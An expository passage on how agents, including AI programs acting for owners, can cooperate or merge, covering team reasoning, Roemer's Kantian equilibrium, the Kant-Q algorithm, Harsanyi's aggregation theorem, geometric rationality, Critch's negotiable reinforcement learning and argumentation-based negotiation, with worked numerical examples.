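*What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes an example from the economist Michael Bacharach in which two people each click on A or B. They get £100 each if both click on A, £1 each if both click on B, and nothing if they click on different letters. Game theorists call this kind of game Hi-Lo. The choice seems obvious, and *Testing team reasoning* cites experimental evidence that almost all players choose the better option.

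Best-reply reasoning does not lead the players to choose A, because both choosing B is also an equilibrium. Each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to choose, so neither has a reason to start with A.

In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) explain why Row cannot justify choosing A by guessing that Column will choose A with probability 0.75. That guess would make A the better choice for Row, but standard theory assumes that each player can reproduce the other's reasoning. If the guess gave Row a good reason to choose A, Column would foresee this and choose A for certain, so the guess of 0.75 would be wrong.

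Caring about the other player does not help either. Both players always get the same payoff, so any weighted average of the two equals each player's own payoff. Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which penalizes inequality, also changes nothing because the payoffs are always equal.

We can easily explain the choice of A if players reason imperfectly. Someone who thinks the other will click at random expects £50 from A and 50p from B. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) accept this explanation but find it unsatisfactory to attribute such an obvious choice to a failure of rationality.

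### Reasoning as a team

Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden each developed a theory of team reasoning. Gold and Sugden set out the shared core as an argument with four premises, all of which the agents must know to be common knowledge:

1. Row and Column are the members of a group.
2. Each identifies with the group, which means that it thinks of the group as a single agent with a single objective.
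3. Each wants to maximise U, a measure of how well the group does.
4. One combination of actions gives a higher U than any other.

Each agent should therefore do its part in that combination. In Hi-Lo, U is the payoff that both players get, so both should choose A. This conclusion is not conditional on the other player choosing A, so it avoids the regress.

In the dilemma game, let U be the average payoff. It is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does, so both should cooperate. But averaging requires both players' payoffs to be in the same units. If we multiply Column's payoffs by 10, U is 16.5 when both cooperate and 25 when Row cooperates and Column defects. Two team reasoners would then agree that Column should exploit Row.

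In the standards game, U is 2.5 for either match, so the fourth premise is false and the argument does not apply. If Row got 4 instead of 3 from a match on A, U would be 3 for A and 2.5 for B. Column would then choose A in the group's interests rather than Row's, even though Column would get more from a match on B.

*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) objects that the theory is too general, because any Pareto optimal outcome can be justified by some choice of U. In the standards game, the group's best outcome is A if U gives slightly more weight to Row's payoff, and B if it gives more weight to Column's. The theory therefore predicts little until someone specifies U.

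### Joining a group

Theorists disagree about what makes an agent identify with a group. Bacharach thinks it depends on how the agent frames the situation, which the agent does not choose. He compares this to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Hi-Lo normally makes people think in terms of "we". The dilemma game does so less reliably, because a player may notice either that both would gain by cooperating or that the other could double-cross them. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert instead bases groups on public commitments. Susan Hurley, another philosopher, thinks we should ask which unit of agency would be best and help to bring it about.

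Bacharach's version also covers doubt about the other agent. Let ω be the probability that any given agent identifies with the group. Those who do so choose the plan with the highest expected U, knowing that anyone else will defect. In the dilemma game, if they plan to cooperate, the expected U is

3ω² + 2.5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + (1 − ω)² = 1 + 3ω − ω².

If they plan to defect, U is 1. They should therefore cooperate however small ω is. This isn't true of every Prisoner's Dilemma. In an example from Gold and Sugden, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. The average when only one cooperates is therefore 5, which is less than under mutual defection, so team reasoners should cooperate only if ω is above 1/2.

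A lone team reasoner is thus easy to exploit. If ω is 0.1 in the dilemma game, a team reasoner expects a payoff of 0.3 from cooperating, but would expect 1.4 from defecting. Gold and Sugden acknowledge that it may cooperate even when it knows the other player is free riding. This is correct by the group's standard, because the average payoff is then 2.5, compared with 1 if both defect. But since the other side never joined the group, it is a poor policy for a program that bargains with its owner's money.

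Sugden's version avoids this by requiring assurance. An agent acts as a team member only if it has reason to believe that the others identify with the group and reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. The assurance must come from outside the argument, for example from public promises or long experience of others doing their part.

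A designer also has to decide which group an agent should join. Two sellers who ask what "we" should do, and don't include their customers in "we", will charge the monopoly price.

### An experiment on team reasoning

Colman and colleagues tested team reasoning on 81 people, mostly students, in five games with three options each. Every game had a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players chose E. Both would earn more by choosing C, but C was not a best reply to itself. The payoffs in one of the games, in pounds, were:

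| | Other chooses C | Other chooses D | Other chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player chooses C | 8, 8 | 9, 6 | 5, 9 |
| Player chooses D | 6, 9 | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |
| Player chooses E | 9, 5 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

Each person played each game once with an anonymous partner, and the experimenters paid them according to the result of one game picked at random. In the game above, 86 percent chose C and 7 percent chose E. In the other four, 53 to 57 percent chose C and 5 to 46 percent chose E, although in two of these the difference was not statistically significant.

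Between 76 and 88 percent of those who chose C expected their partner to choose it too. Someone who expects C can earn £9 instead of £8 by switching to another option, so these players knowingly gave up a pound rather than choose the best reply in money.

They may still have been maximising individual utilities that included their partner's payoff. If a player gives that payoff weight w and expects the partner to choose C, C is worth 8 + 8w in the game above and E is worth 9 + 5w. C is the best reply if w is at least 1/3. The same weight is enough in three of the other games, and a weight of 1/2 is enough in the last.

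The same people also made choices in four short stories, and these are harder to explain by a fixed weight. Each player chose an amount for themselves and an amount for their partner:

| Story | Cooperative option (self, partner) | Selfish option (self, partner) | Chose cooperative option | Chose selfish option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting for charity | £5, £6 | £6, £4 | 59% | 35% |
| Playing poker | £4, £5 | £5, £2 | 22% | 59% |

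Far fewer people cooperated in the poker story than in the charity story, even though the players kept the money in both. Someone who gave the partner's payoff a fixed weight should have been more willing to cooperate at poker, because the selfish option gained the player £1 in both stories but cost the partner £3 in the poker story and only £2 in the charity story. The result supports Bacharach's view that framing matters, although the charity story may simply have made people care more about their partner.

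### Could a different utility do the same?

A modeller can add the group's success to an agent's utility instead of changing how the agent reasons. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) models loyalty this way. A loyal member gains utility when teammates succeed and finds effort less of a burden. In the dilemma game, an agent whose utility is the average payoff will always cooperate, because cooperating raises the average from 2.5 to 3 if the other player cooperates and from 1 to 2.5 if the other player defects. It then makes the same choices as a team reasoner in Bacharach's version.

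Like Luce and Raiffa, the game theorist Ken Binmore assumes that the payoffs already include everything the agents care about, and he dismisses arguments for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs in the table represent what each agent wants when it acts as an individual, and that it may want something else when it acts as a member of a group.

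They also argue that changing the payoffs is not always enough. In their example, if both agents take the average payoff as their own utility, each gets 8 when both cooperate, 6 when both defect and 5 when only one cooperates. Both now have the same objective, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as in Hi-Lo. They still need a reason to expect cooperation from each other. (Sen's account of commitment also leaves each individual to choose separately.)

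This reply succeeds as an account of what perfectly rational agents can work out, but it is weaker as an account of behaviour. An agent that shared the objective and thought the other equally likely to cooperate or not would also cooperate, because it would expect 6.5 instead of 5.5. People could choose A in Hi-Lo for the same reason, so that choice does not show that they reason as a team.

### What would I want everyone to do?

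The economist John Roemer argues that agents can cooperate without adopting a group objective. *How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer, 2015) defines a simple Kantian equilibrium as the action that each agent would most want everyone to take. It is named after Immanuel Kant's principle that we should act only in ways we could want everyone to act. Roemer's agents need not care about each other. For example, two hunters who cannot catch a deer alone may hunt together simply because each wants to eat.

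In the dilemma game, Row compares getting 3 if everyone cooperates with getting 1 if everyone defects, so it cooperates. Column does the same. Each player considers only its own payoffs, so multiplying Column's by 10 makes no difference. This is an advantage over a team that maximises an average.

The Kantian answer can be to defect some of the time. Suppose a lone defector gets 7 instead of 5, and the agents can choose at random. If everyone cooperates with probability p, each agent's expected payoff is 3p² + 7p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which is highest when p is 5/6. Each agent then defects a sixth of the time and expects about 3.08, slightly more than the 3 it would get if everyone always cooperated.

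In the standards game, Row most wants everyone to choose A, and Column most wants everyone to choose B. No single action is best for both, so there is no simple Kantian equilibrium. If each firm chooses the standard it wants everyone to choose, their choices don't match and both get nothing.

Roemer makes the game symmetric by describing the actions as going for one's own favourite or for the other's. But if both firms take the same action, they fail to match. The best they can do is for each to go for its own favourite with probability 1/2. Each then expects 1.25, slightly more than the 1.2 from the random Nash equilibrium, but less than the 2 a firm would get by giving way to one that insists. A shared coin toss would give each 2.5, but the simple rule does not lead to one.

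### Agents in different positions

When agents have different preferences, Roemer (2018) uses another test. A set of actions is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no agent wants to scale everyone's action up or down by the same factor. The test applies to actions that come in amounts, such as hours of fishing or contributions to a common fund, but not to a choice between two standards.

The result can leave someone worse off than if no one cooperated. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) gives the example of two people with incomes of 1 and 3 who can contribute to a public good. Each person's payoff is the total contribution multiplied by the income they keep.

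| | Poorer person contributes | Richer person contributes | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5, 2.25 |
| Multiplicative Kantian equilibrium | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1, 3 |
| Grillo's equal gains | 0.19 | 1.81 | 1.625, 2.375 |

In the Kantian equilibrium, both give half their income, and the poorer person loses. Grillo proposes counting two people as behaving alike if their actions bring them equal gains over the Nash equilibrium. Each then asks which of these pairs of actions they would prefer, and both gain 0.125.

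Grillo accepts that comparing gains requires common units. The agents can avoid needing them by agreeing on a target, such as Nash's bargaining solution, and then measuring everyone's progress towards it. But agreeing on the target already settles how to share the gain, which is the hardest part of the negotiation.

### Facing agents who do not reciprocate

An agent that follows the simple Kantian rule in the dilemma game gets nothing from a defector. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, show that the multiplicative test can avoid this exploitation, depending on the reference point.

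Suppose each unit that either agent contributes is worth 1 to each of them, and contributing x units reduces the contributor's payoff by x²/2. An ordinary maximiser always contributes 1, so two of them get 1.5 each. Two Kantians contribute 2 each and get 2 each. If a Kantian meets an ordinary maximiser and chooses a contribution at which it would not prefer to scale both contributions by the same factor, it contributes 1.62 and gets 1.31, while the maximiser gets 2.12.

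Sloev and Lianos instead scale only the part of each agent's contribution above the selfish level of 1. The maximiser contributes nothing above that level, so scaling doesn't change its contribution. The Kantian's test therefore becomes an ordinary best-reply calculation, so the Kantian also contributes 1, and both get 1.5. Two Kantians can still get 2 each.

However, the Kantian has to know what the other agent will do. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* finds that Kantians have an advantage over Nash players only if they can identify whom they are facing. Otherwise, natural selection favours the Nash players. Gauthier's constrained maximisers similarly depend on being able to tell what kind of agent they are facing.

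The economists Alger and Weibull propose an agent that maximises a weighted average of its actual payoff and the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. In the dilemma game, this agent always cooperates if the second payoff has a weight above 1/2. According to *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026), such preferences are evolutionarily stable when similar agents tend to meet each other.

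### Kant-Q

Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, turned the Kantian question into a learning algorithm. Each agent estimates the value of each action in each situation, as in ordinary Q-learning. After every step, it sees its own reward and a bit showing whether all the agents took the same action. It updates its estimates only if they all did, so it learns what each action is worth when everyone takes it. Bharadwaj and colleagues proved that, in symmetric games, all the agents' estimates converge to the same values as long as the agents keep trying every common action.

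They first tested Kant-Q on a repeated dilemma game with the same payoffs as here. After 300,000 steps, the Kant-Q agents always cooperated. Q-learners that each received the average reward also cooperated, but ordinary Q-learners always defected.

The second test was a simulated fishery. Each month, every agent requests a catch of up to 50 tons from a lake that holds at most 20 tons per agent. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit, unless so few are left that the lake collapses. The best common policy is for each agent to take 10 tons from a full lake, which gives everyone 120 tons over a year. The table gives the average results after training.

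| Learning method | Months fished, 5 agents | Catch per agent | Months fished, 200 agents | Catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 tons | 12 | 120 tons |
| Kant-Q, separate exploration | 5.4 | 50 tons | 1 | 20 tons |
| Q-learning, own reward | 1 | 20 tons | 1 | 20 tons |
| Q-learning, average reward | 12 | 113 tons | 1 | 20 tons |

Agents that explored separately almost never took the same action, so they rarely learned anything. Agents that share exploration start from a common random seed, so they all try the same action at the same time. Kant-Q's success in the fishery therefore depends on an agreement made before learning begins.

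The average-reward figures are for agents that explored 10 percent of the time. The 200 agents did better with more exploration but never averaged more than 48 tons. The five agents in the table came close to the best total but divided it unequally, because their reward depended only on the total. Here an agent that aims for its group's success behaves differently from one that acts on what everyone should do.

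An obvious objection to the Kantian question is that my cooperating does not make you cooperate. Bharadwaj and colleagues reply that AI agents may run the same code and therefore reason alike, and they recommend Kant-Q for copies of one system. Kant-Q assumes that the other agent is a copy, while Tennenholtz's programs check whether it is.

An agent trained in the repeated dilemma game, with future rewards discounted by 10 percent a round, learns to value cooperating at 30 and defecting at 28. If it then meets a program that always defects, its cooperation is never matched, so it never lowers the value it gives to cooperating. It keeps cooperating and gets nothing in return. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest having the agent test whether the others are Kantian and play an ordinary best reply if they are not. A defector would then have a reason to imitate a Kantian until it had passed the test.

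## Merging two utility maximisers into one agent

Team reasoners need a measure of how well their group does, but the theory of team reasoning doesn't supply one. Two agents can also merge permanently, for example when two firms become a single company or two countries build one machine to act for both. They have less choice of measure, because if the merged agent must maximise expected utility, its utility function can take only one form.

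### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, presented this result as a theorem about how a society should judge policies, but it applies to any group. The modern version has three conditions:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If some member also prefers it, the group prefers it too. This is the Pareto condition.

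The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with positive weights. Harsanyi originally required only that the group be indifferent whenever all its members are, which also allows zero or negative weights.

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a simple proof. Let each agent's utility run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and let the group's utility be 0 when both agents get their worst. Let w be the group's utility when Row gets its best outcome and Column gets its worst, and let v be the group's utility when Column gets its best and Row gets its worst. Let X be any outcome, with utility a for Row and s for Column.

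1. Suppose another outcome is worth a to Row and 0 to Column. Row finds it exactly as good as a gamble with probability a of its best outcome and otherwise its worst, and Column gets 0 either way. The group must be indifferent too, so it values this outcome at aw. By the same reasoning, it values an outcome worth 0 to Row and s to Column at sv.
2. Compare two coin tosses. One yields X on heads and the worst outcome for both agents on tails. The other yields a for Row and 0 for Column on heads, and 0 for Row and s for Column on tails. Row expects a/2 and Column s/2 from either toss, so the group must be indifferent between them.
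3. The group values the first toss at half its utility for X and the second at (aw + sv)/2. Its utility for X is therefore aw + sv.

The proof assumes that we can combine any outcome for Row with any outcome for Column. That isn't true in the standards game, where no outcome gives Row 3 and Column nothing. The theorem holds without this assumption, although more than one set of weights may then fit. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) adds that a group that nearly meets the Pareto condition will have a utility close to a weighted sum.

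The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and their effect depends on each firm's arbitrary unit of utility. As with a team's objective, the choice of weights determines which standard the merged firm adopts, so the firms still have to bargain over the weights.

### One cake and two owners

In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo used an example to argue that weighted sums are too inflexible. Alice and Bob each value cake linearly, so twice as much cake is worth twice as much to them. If they merge, the merged agent gives all the cake to whichever of them has the larger weight. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care how it divides the cake, so the slightest inducement could make it give everything to one of them. For example, one of Alice's allies might offer the pair cheaper pies on condition that Alice eats them.

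Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had earlier described a starker case. One AI's goal is to turn at least 60 percent of the universe into paperclips, and another's is to turn at least 60 percent into staples. A merged agent that gives both goals equal weight will pursue whichever is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. If both AIs know the odds beforehand, the one with the less likely goal will refuse to merge.

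In both cases a coin toss is the obvious compromise, but a VNM agent can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because the expected utility of the toss lies between theirs. In the standards game with equal weights, the merged firm values A, B and a fair coin toss between them at 2.5 each.

### Is a fair coin better than either result?

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's theorem on these grounds. In Diamond's example, a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people. It can give the good to the first person or toss a coin. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

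The independence axiom rules this out. Suppose the government is indifferent about which person gets the good. We can then replace "the second person gets it on tails" with "the first person gets it on tails" without making the toss any better or worse. The first person now gets the good either way, so the original toss was no better than giving it to the first person outright.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, mention a court case that supports Diamond's intuition. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at Holmes's trial said that lots should have decided who had to go, since this was the only way to put people with equal rights on an equal footing. He added that lots would guard against partiality, which is a reason to use them even if a fair chance has no value in itself.

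One objection to Diamond is that a government that prefers a coin toss to either result should ignore the result and toss again, forever. Epstein and Segal reply that the loser has already had a fair chance, so the two people no longer have equal claims. They give an example with one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. If society maximises the product of the two people's expected utilities, it should toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects 7, and the product is 49. If the loser got all the money, each would expect 6.5.

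Once the coin has landed, the winner has 12 and the loser 2, a product of 24. Giving the loser all the money would raise the product to 10 × 3 = 30. A society that ignored the earlier toss would therefore abandon its plan, but one that counts what each person could have won would stick to it, because it still compares 49 with 42.25.

Epstein and Segal also proved a theorem to replace Harsanyi's. They dropped independence for the group. They assumed that if two options are equally good for the group but its members disagree about which is better, an even chance of each is better for the group than either option alone. They added a symmetry condition, under which a 30–70 mixture of two equally good options is as good as a 70–30 one. The group must then maximise a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. For two people, the product in Nash's bargaining solution is one such function.

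Harsanyi argued in 1975 that even if random allocation were valuable, accidents of birth already provide it. Few people would want the state to reassign everyone's genes by lottery. Epstein and Segal agree that an artificial lottery is no better than a natural one, and reply that a second lottery is unnecessary if the first gave everyone a fair chance. But their theory doesn't specify when to start counting lotteries. If two firms merge, someone has to decide whether one firm's earlier bad luck strengthens its claim now.

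### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI, also rejects the independence axiom. Garrabrant proposes geometric rationality, in which an agent made up of several sets of preferences maximises a weighted geometric average of their expected utilities. With two sets of preferences and equal weights, this is the same as maximising the product of the two expected utilities.

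Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, again called Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is also an 80 percent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

| | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 3 | 2 | 6 |
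| California | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 2.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.6 | 2 | 17.2 |

If California were not an option, the couple would choose Boston. But the California offer has an 80 percent chance of coming, and Bob does so well in that case that they plan to move to Atlanta if it doesn't come. The Atlanta and Boston plans differ only in the 20 percent of cases without an offer, so under independence the couple should still choose Boston.

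Agents that violate independence may be open to exploitation. If the offer doesn't come, a stranger could ask the couple for a penny to let them move to Boston instead of Atlanta. They prefer Boston when California isn't available, so it seems they should pay, which would mean paying to undo their own plan. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they follow the plan that was best before they knew whether the offer would come. Bob accepts Atlanta in return for the chance he had of California.

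This requires a lot of Bob, because he is now choosing between two cities and the world in which he moved to California doesn't exist. A commenter suggested that the couple would do better with an insurance contract, under which they move to Boston and Bob compensates Alice. Garrabrant agreed that this would be better if Bob could compensate her efficiently, but he had deliberately chosen a decision so large that Bob might not be able to.

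When agents can pay each other, doing so can be far better than splitting things or tossing coins. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes a pile of tokens that are worth far more to Bob than to Alice, and points out that Nash's solution, applied to the tokens alone, gives each of them half. With 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob, Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob instead takes every token and pays Alice half the proceeds, he still gets $500 million and so does she. Commenters disagreed about whether an equal split of the money is fair, since nearly all of it comes from Bob's ability to exchange the tokens.

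### In defence of the weighted sum

A defender of independence can count fairness as part of the outcome. Getting the good after a fair toss is then a different outcome from getting it by decree, and living in Atlanta after missing a job in California is different from simply living in Atlanta. If Alice and Bob each care about being treated fairly, their utilities will reflect this, and so will any weighted sum of them. The merged agent can then prefer to toss a coin without violating any axiom.

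Redescribing outcomes to include fairness works only if the members themselves care about fairness. If neither does, and both like a fair and an unfair procedure equally well, the Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent between them too. The reply also faces the familiar objection that a theorist who can redescribe outcomes freely can make any choice consistent with the independence axiom.

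The cake example is less troubling than it looks, because it depends on what linear utility means. Alice and Bob are each indifferent between half a cake for certain and an even chance of a whole one. People who feel this way about cake have little reason to object to an agent that gives one of them everything, provided each had a good enough chance beforehand. Most of us would rather have the half for certain, so we imagine that they would too. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues similarly that intuitions about how to distribute good things aren't reliable guides to distributing utility. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the values people would have if they knew more and had thought longer.)

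If each extra piece of cake is worth less the more one has, a weighted sum can favour splitting the cake. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses an example in which no cake is worth 0 to each person, half a cake 20 and a whole cake 30. If Alice has weight w and Bob has weight 1 − w, the merged agent values giving Alice everything at 30w, giving Bob everything at 30(1 − w), and splitting the cake in half at 20. It therefore splits the cake whenever w is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the agent can cut the cake anywhere and each person's utility is the square root of their share, every weight leads to a different division. For example, Alice gets 69 percent of the cake if her weight is 0.6.

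Similarly, in the dilemma game, an agent that controls both players makes both cooperate if Row's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.7, it makes Row defect and Column cooperate, because the weighted total is then 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, compared with 3 if both cooperate. Column would get 0, less than the 1 it could expect without merging, so it would not agree to that weight.

The strongest defence applies even to groups that reject independence. Critch proved that every Pareto optimal policy for a jointly owned machine maximises some weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities. If the machine can choose at random between policies at the start, then for any two achievable pairs of expected utilities, every point on the line between them is also achievable, so the set of achievable pairs is convex. At any point on its outer edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting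 through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. If a policy doesn't maximise any weighted sum, some other policy would be better for both owners.

Coin tosses are still possible. In the standards game, the edge between matching on A and matching on B is a straight line, and with equal weights every point on it has the same value. The firms can agree to toss a coin before they merge, then build an agent that maximises Row's utility if the coin lands heads and Column's if it lands tails. The merged agent doesn't need to prefer the toss, because the firms made it before building the agent.

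Garrabrant's couple also maximise a weighted sum, but with different weights in each problem. They prefer Boston to Atlanta only if Alice's weight is less than twice Bob's. Once California is possible, their plan is best only if her weight is at least twice his. If they had planned their whole lives at the start, one set of weights would have covered the whole plan. The dispute over independence is therefore partly about when a partnership sets its weights and whether a change in its prospects is a good reason to revise them.

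### Lies, broken agreements and procedures

One commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that Alice and Bob can both gain from an agent that doesn't care who gets the cake. Suppose their joint budget can buy either 12 cakes for whoever is cheaper to supply or 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. If they split the budget evenly, each gets 5.5 cakes on average. If the merged agent spends everything on whoever is cheaper, each gets 6 on average.

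Ngo accepts this but replies that it works only under ideal conditions. Alice and Bob have reasons to lie about how much it takes to supply them. And once one of them learns that the other will get everything, whether through a coin toss or otherwise, the loser has a strong incentive to break the agreement.

Alice and Bob can also lie about their utilities. Suppose the merged agent in Critch's example gives them equal weights, and Alice claims that a whole cake is worth 45 to her instead of 30. The agent then values giving her the whole cake at 22.5 and splitting it at 20, so she gets it all. An outside observer who knew both utility functions could add them up, but Alice and Bob can only learn each other's by asking.

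Ngo therefore proposes that agents bargain over how they will make decisions instead of over a utility function. They should look for incentive-compatible procedures, meaning ones that each agent does best by following. For example, each agent could control one type of decision, or they could vote or take turns at random. They also wouldn't have to agree in advance on what to do in every possible situation.

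Ngo's main example of such a procedure is "I cut, you choose". If Alice cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, she gets half by her own standards whichever piece Bob takes. Bob gets at least half by his, because he takes the piece he prefers. Neither needs to know or trust the other's utility function.

But the procedure doesn't always reward honesty. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla. Alice likes only chocolate, and Bob likes both equally. If Alice knows Bob's tastes, she can put all the vanilla and a sliver of chocolate in one piece and the rest of the chocolate in the other. Bob will take the slightly larger piece, and Alice will get almost everything she wants. Bob would have done better to convince her beforehand that he preferred chocolate. The procedure guarantees each of them half, but they still have reasons to hide or misstate their tastes.

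It also doesn't help in the standards game, because the firms can't divide a standard. For disagreements about values, Ngo favours a random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Two voters with different favourites can both switch to a compromise if they both prefer it to the gamble. Ngo notes that this gives voters an incentive to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions. Ngo describes the whole approach as vague and tentative, and it doesn't yet include a general method for finding a good procedure or for showing that rational agents would agree to it.

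### When the members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Critch studied a machine whose two owners have different beliefs as well as different utilities, and found that giving their utilities fixed weights is then no longer Pareto optimal. The machine should instead judge each owner's interests by that owner's own beliefs, and shift weight over time towards the owner whose beliefs better predicted its observations.

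Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thinks an event has an 80 percent chance of happening while Bob thinks it has a 20 percent chance. If the event happens, the machine multiplies each weight by the probability that person gave it:

- Alice: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- Bob: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Dividing by the total, 0.5, gives new weights of 0.8 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob. If the event doesn't happen, the weights are 0.2 for Alice and 0.8 for Bob.

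The machine updates the weights it gives to Alice's and Bob's values by Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. In his proof, Critch imagines that a hidden coin toss decides whether Alice or Bob is right about both how the world works and what the machine should value. Each person's weight is the probability that the toss made them right, so evidence that supports Alice's beliefs also increases the influence of her values.

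If the machine is dividing the cake from Critch's example, a weight of 0.8 is enough for Alice to get all of it. Before the event, each expects to win the cake with a probability of 80 percent, which is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24, while splitting it would be worth only 20. The shift in weights therefore works like a bet that both are glad to make, with influence over the machine as the stake. If their probabilities for the event had been 60 and 40 percent, the weights would have moved only to 0.6 and 0.4, and the machine would have split the cake.

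Alice and Bob can't both be right about the odds. If the true chance is 50 percent, each has an expected utility of 15, which is less than the value of half a cake. Whatever the true chance is, the split would have given at least one of them a higher expected utility. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, cites a related objection to the Pareto condition, that people have authority over their own tastes but their beliefs about the facts don't deserve the same deference. Critch's rule gives owners what they want when they sign the contract, which may not be what serves them best.

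Critch assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have learned what they can from those beliefs. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should try to obtain it, perhaps in return for some of her influence, instead of betting against him. Critch also acknowledges that owners may misreport their beliefs, their utilities or what they could get without an agreement.

If five events like the one above all went Alice's way, her weight would be 1,024 times Bob's. Bob agreed to this in advance, but he would now have almost no say in what the machine does and good reason to want to leave.

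### Groups and members as the same kind of thing

Kulveit (2024) argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that AI safety research needs a theory of agents made up of other agents, such as a company made up of departments. The theory should represent groups and their members as the same kind of mathematical object, so that it still applies when the members are themselves groups. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. Nash's solution also fails this test, because it yields an agreement rather than an agent.

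Harsanyi's merged agent passes this test because, like its members, it has a VNM utility function. But Kulveit also wants to describe conflicts between a group and its members, groups that gain power at their members' expense, and groups that are kind to their members. A weighted sum describes these poorly. Once the cake is divided, the merged agent has no reason to care whether Bob feels cheated, unless Bob's own utility includes that.

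A commenter on Kulveit's essay suggested testing whether a set of agents counts as one agent by asking whether some combination of beliefs and goals would make their joint choice the only best one. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss coins, each may have a good reason, such as a belief that the other can predict its choice. But no goal for the pair makes tossing coins better than every fixed choice, so by this test they aren't a single agent. Diamond's fair-minded government would fail the test for a similar reason.

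In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent groups and their members as probability distributions over outcomes. An agent gives a high probability to outcomes it favours, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. Lee and colleagues chose this definition because language models learn by maximising the same quantity. A member benefits from joining a group if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

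Suppose two agents each assign a probability of 69.9 percent to a compromise, 30 percent to their own favourite and 0.1 percent to the other's favourite. One way to combine them is to average their probabilities, which is equivalent to choosing one agent at random as dictator. Each agent's expected utility then falls from −0.62 to −1.47, because the other's favourite now has a probability of 15 percent. Another way is to multiply the two agents' probabilities for each outcome, take the square roots and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives the compromise 95 percent and each favourite 2.4 percent, and each agent's expected utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53.

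Lee and colleagues proved that whenever averaging benefits some members, it harms others. The multiplicative method, which is equivalent to adding the members' utilities, can benefit everyone, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With only two, as when the firms must match on either A or B, any gain for one agent is a loss for the other. Even with three or more outcomes, some agents are so incompatible that no set of weights makes them all better off.

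## Negotiating over reasons and values instead of fixed utilities

A merged agent's choices depend on how much its members want each outcome, but not on why. The same is true of Nash's bargaining solution. But negotiators spend much of their time giving reasons, and a good reason can change what the other side will accept. In the 1990s, computer scientists began to design programs that could negotiate this way.

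### An argument that opens a deal

Researchers call this approach argumentation-based negotiation. In *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998) define an argument as a message meant to change the hearer's intentions. Each of their agents has desires, which may conflict, and chooses a consistent set of them as its goals. It then forms intentions that serve those goals, and other agents try to influence these intentions.

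In the same year, *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* by Parsons, Sierra and Jennings described a protocol in which agents can attach an explanation to any offer or refusal. In one dialogue, A offers service Y in return for service X. B replies that it doesn't need Y but does need Z, so A offers Z instead. If B had simply refused, A would have had to guess what to offer next.

B's goals stay the same throughout this dialogue. Prakken, in *A Model of Negotiation as Argumentation*, outlines an exchange in which the hearer can give one up:

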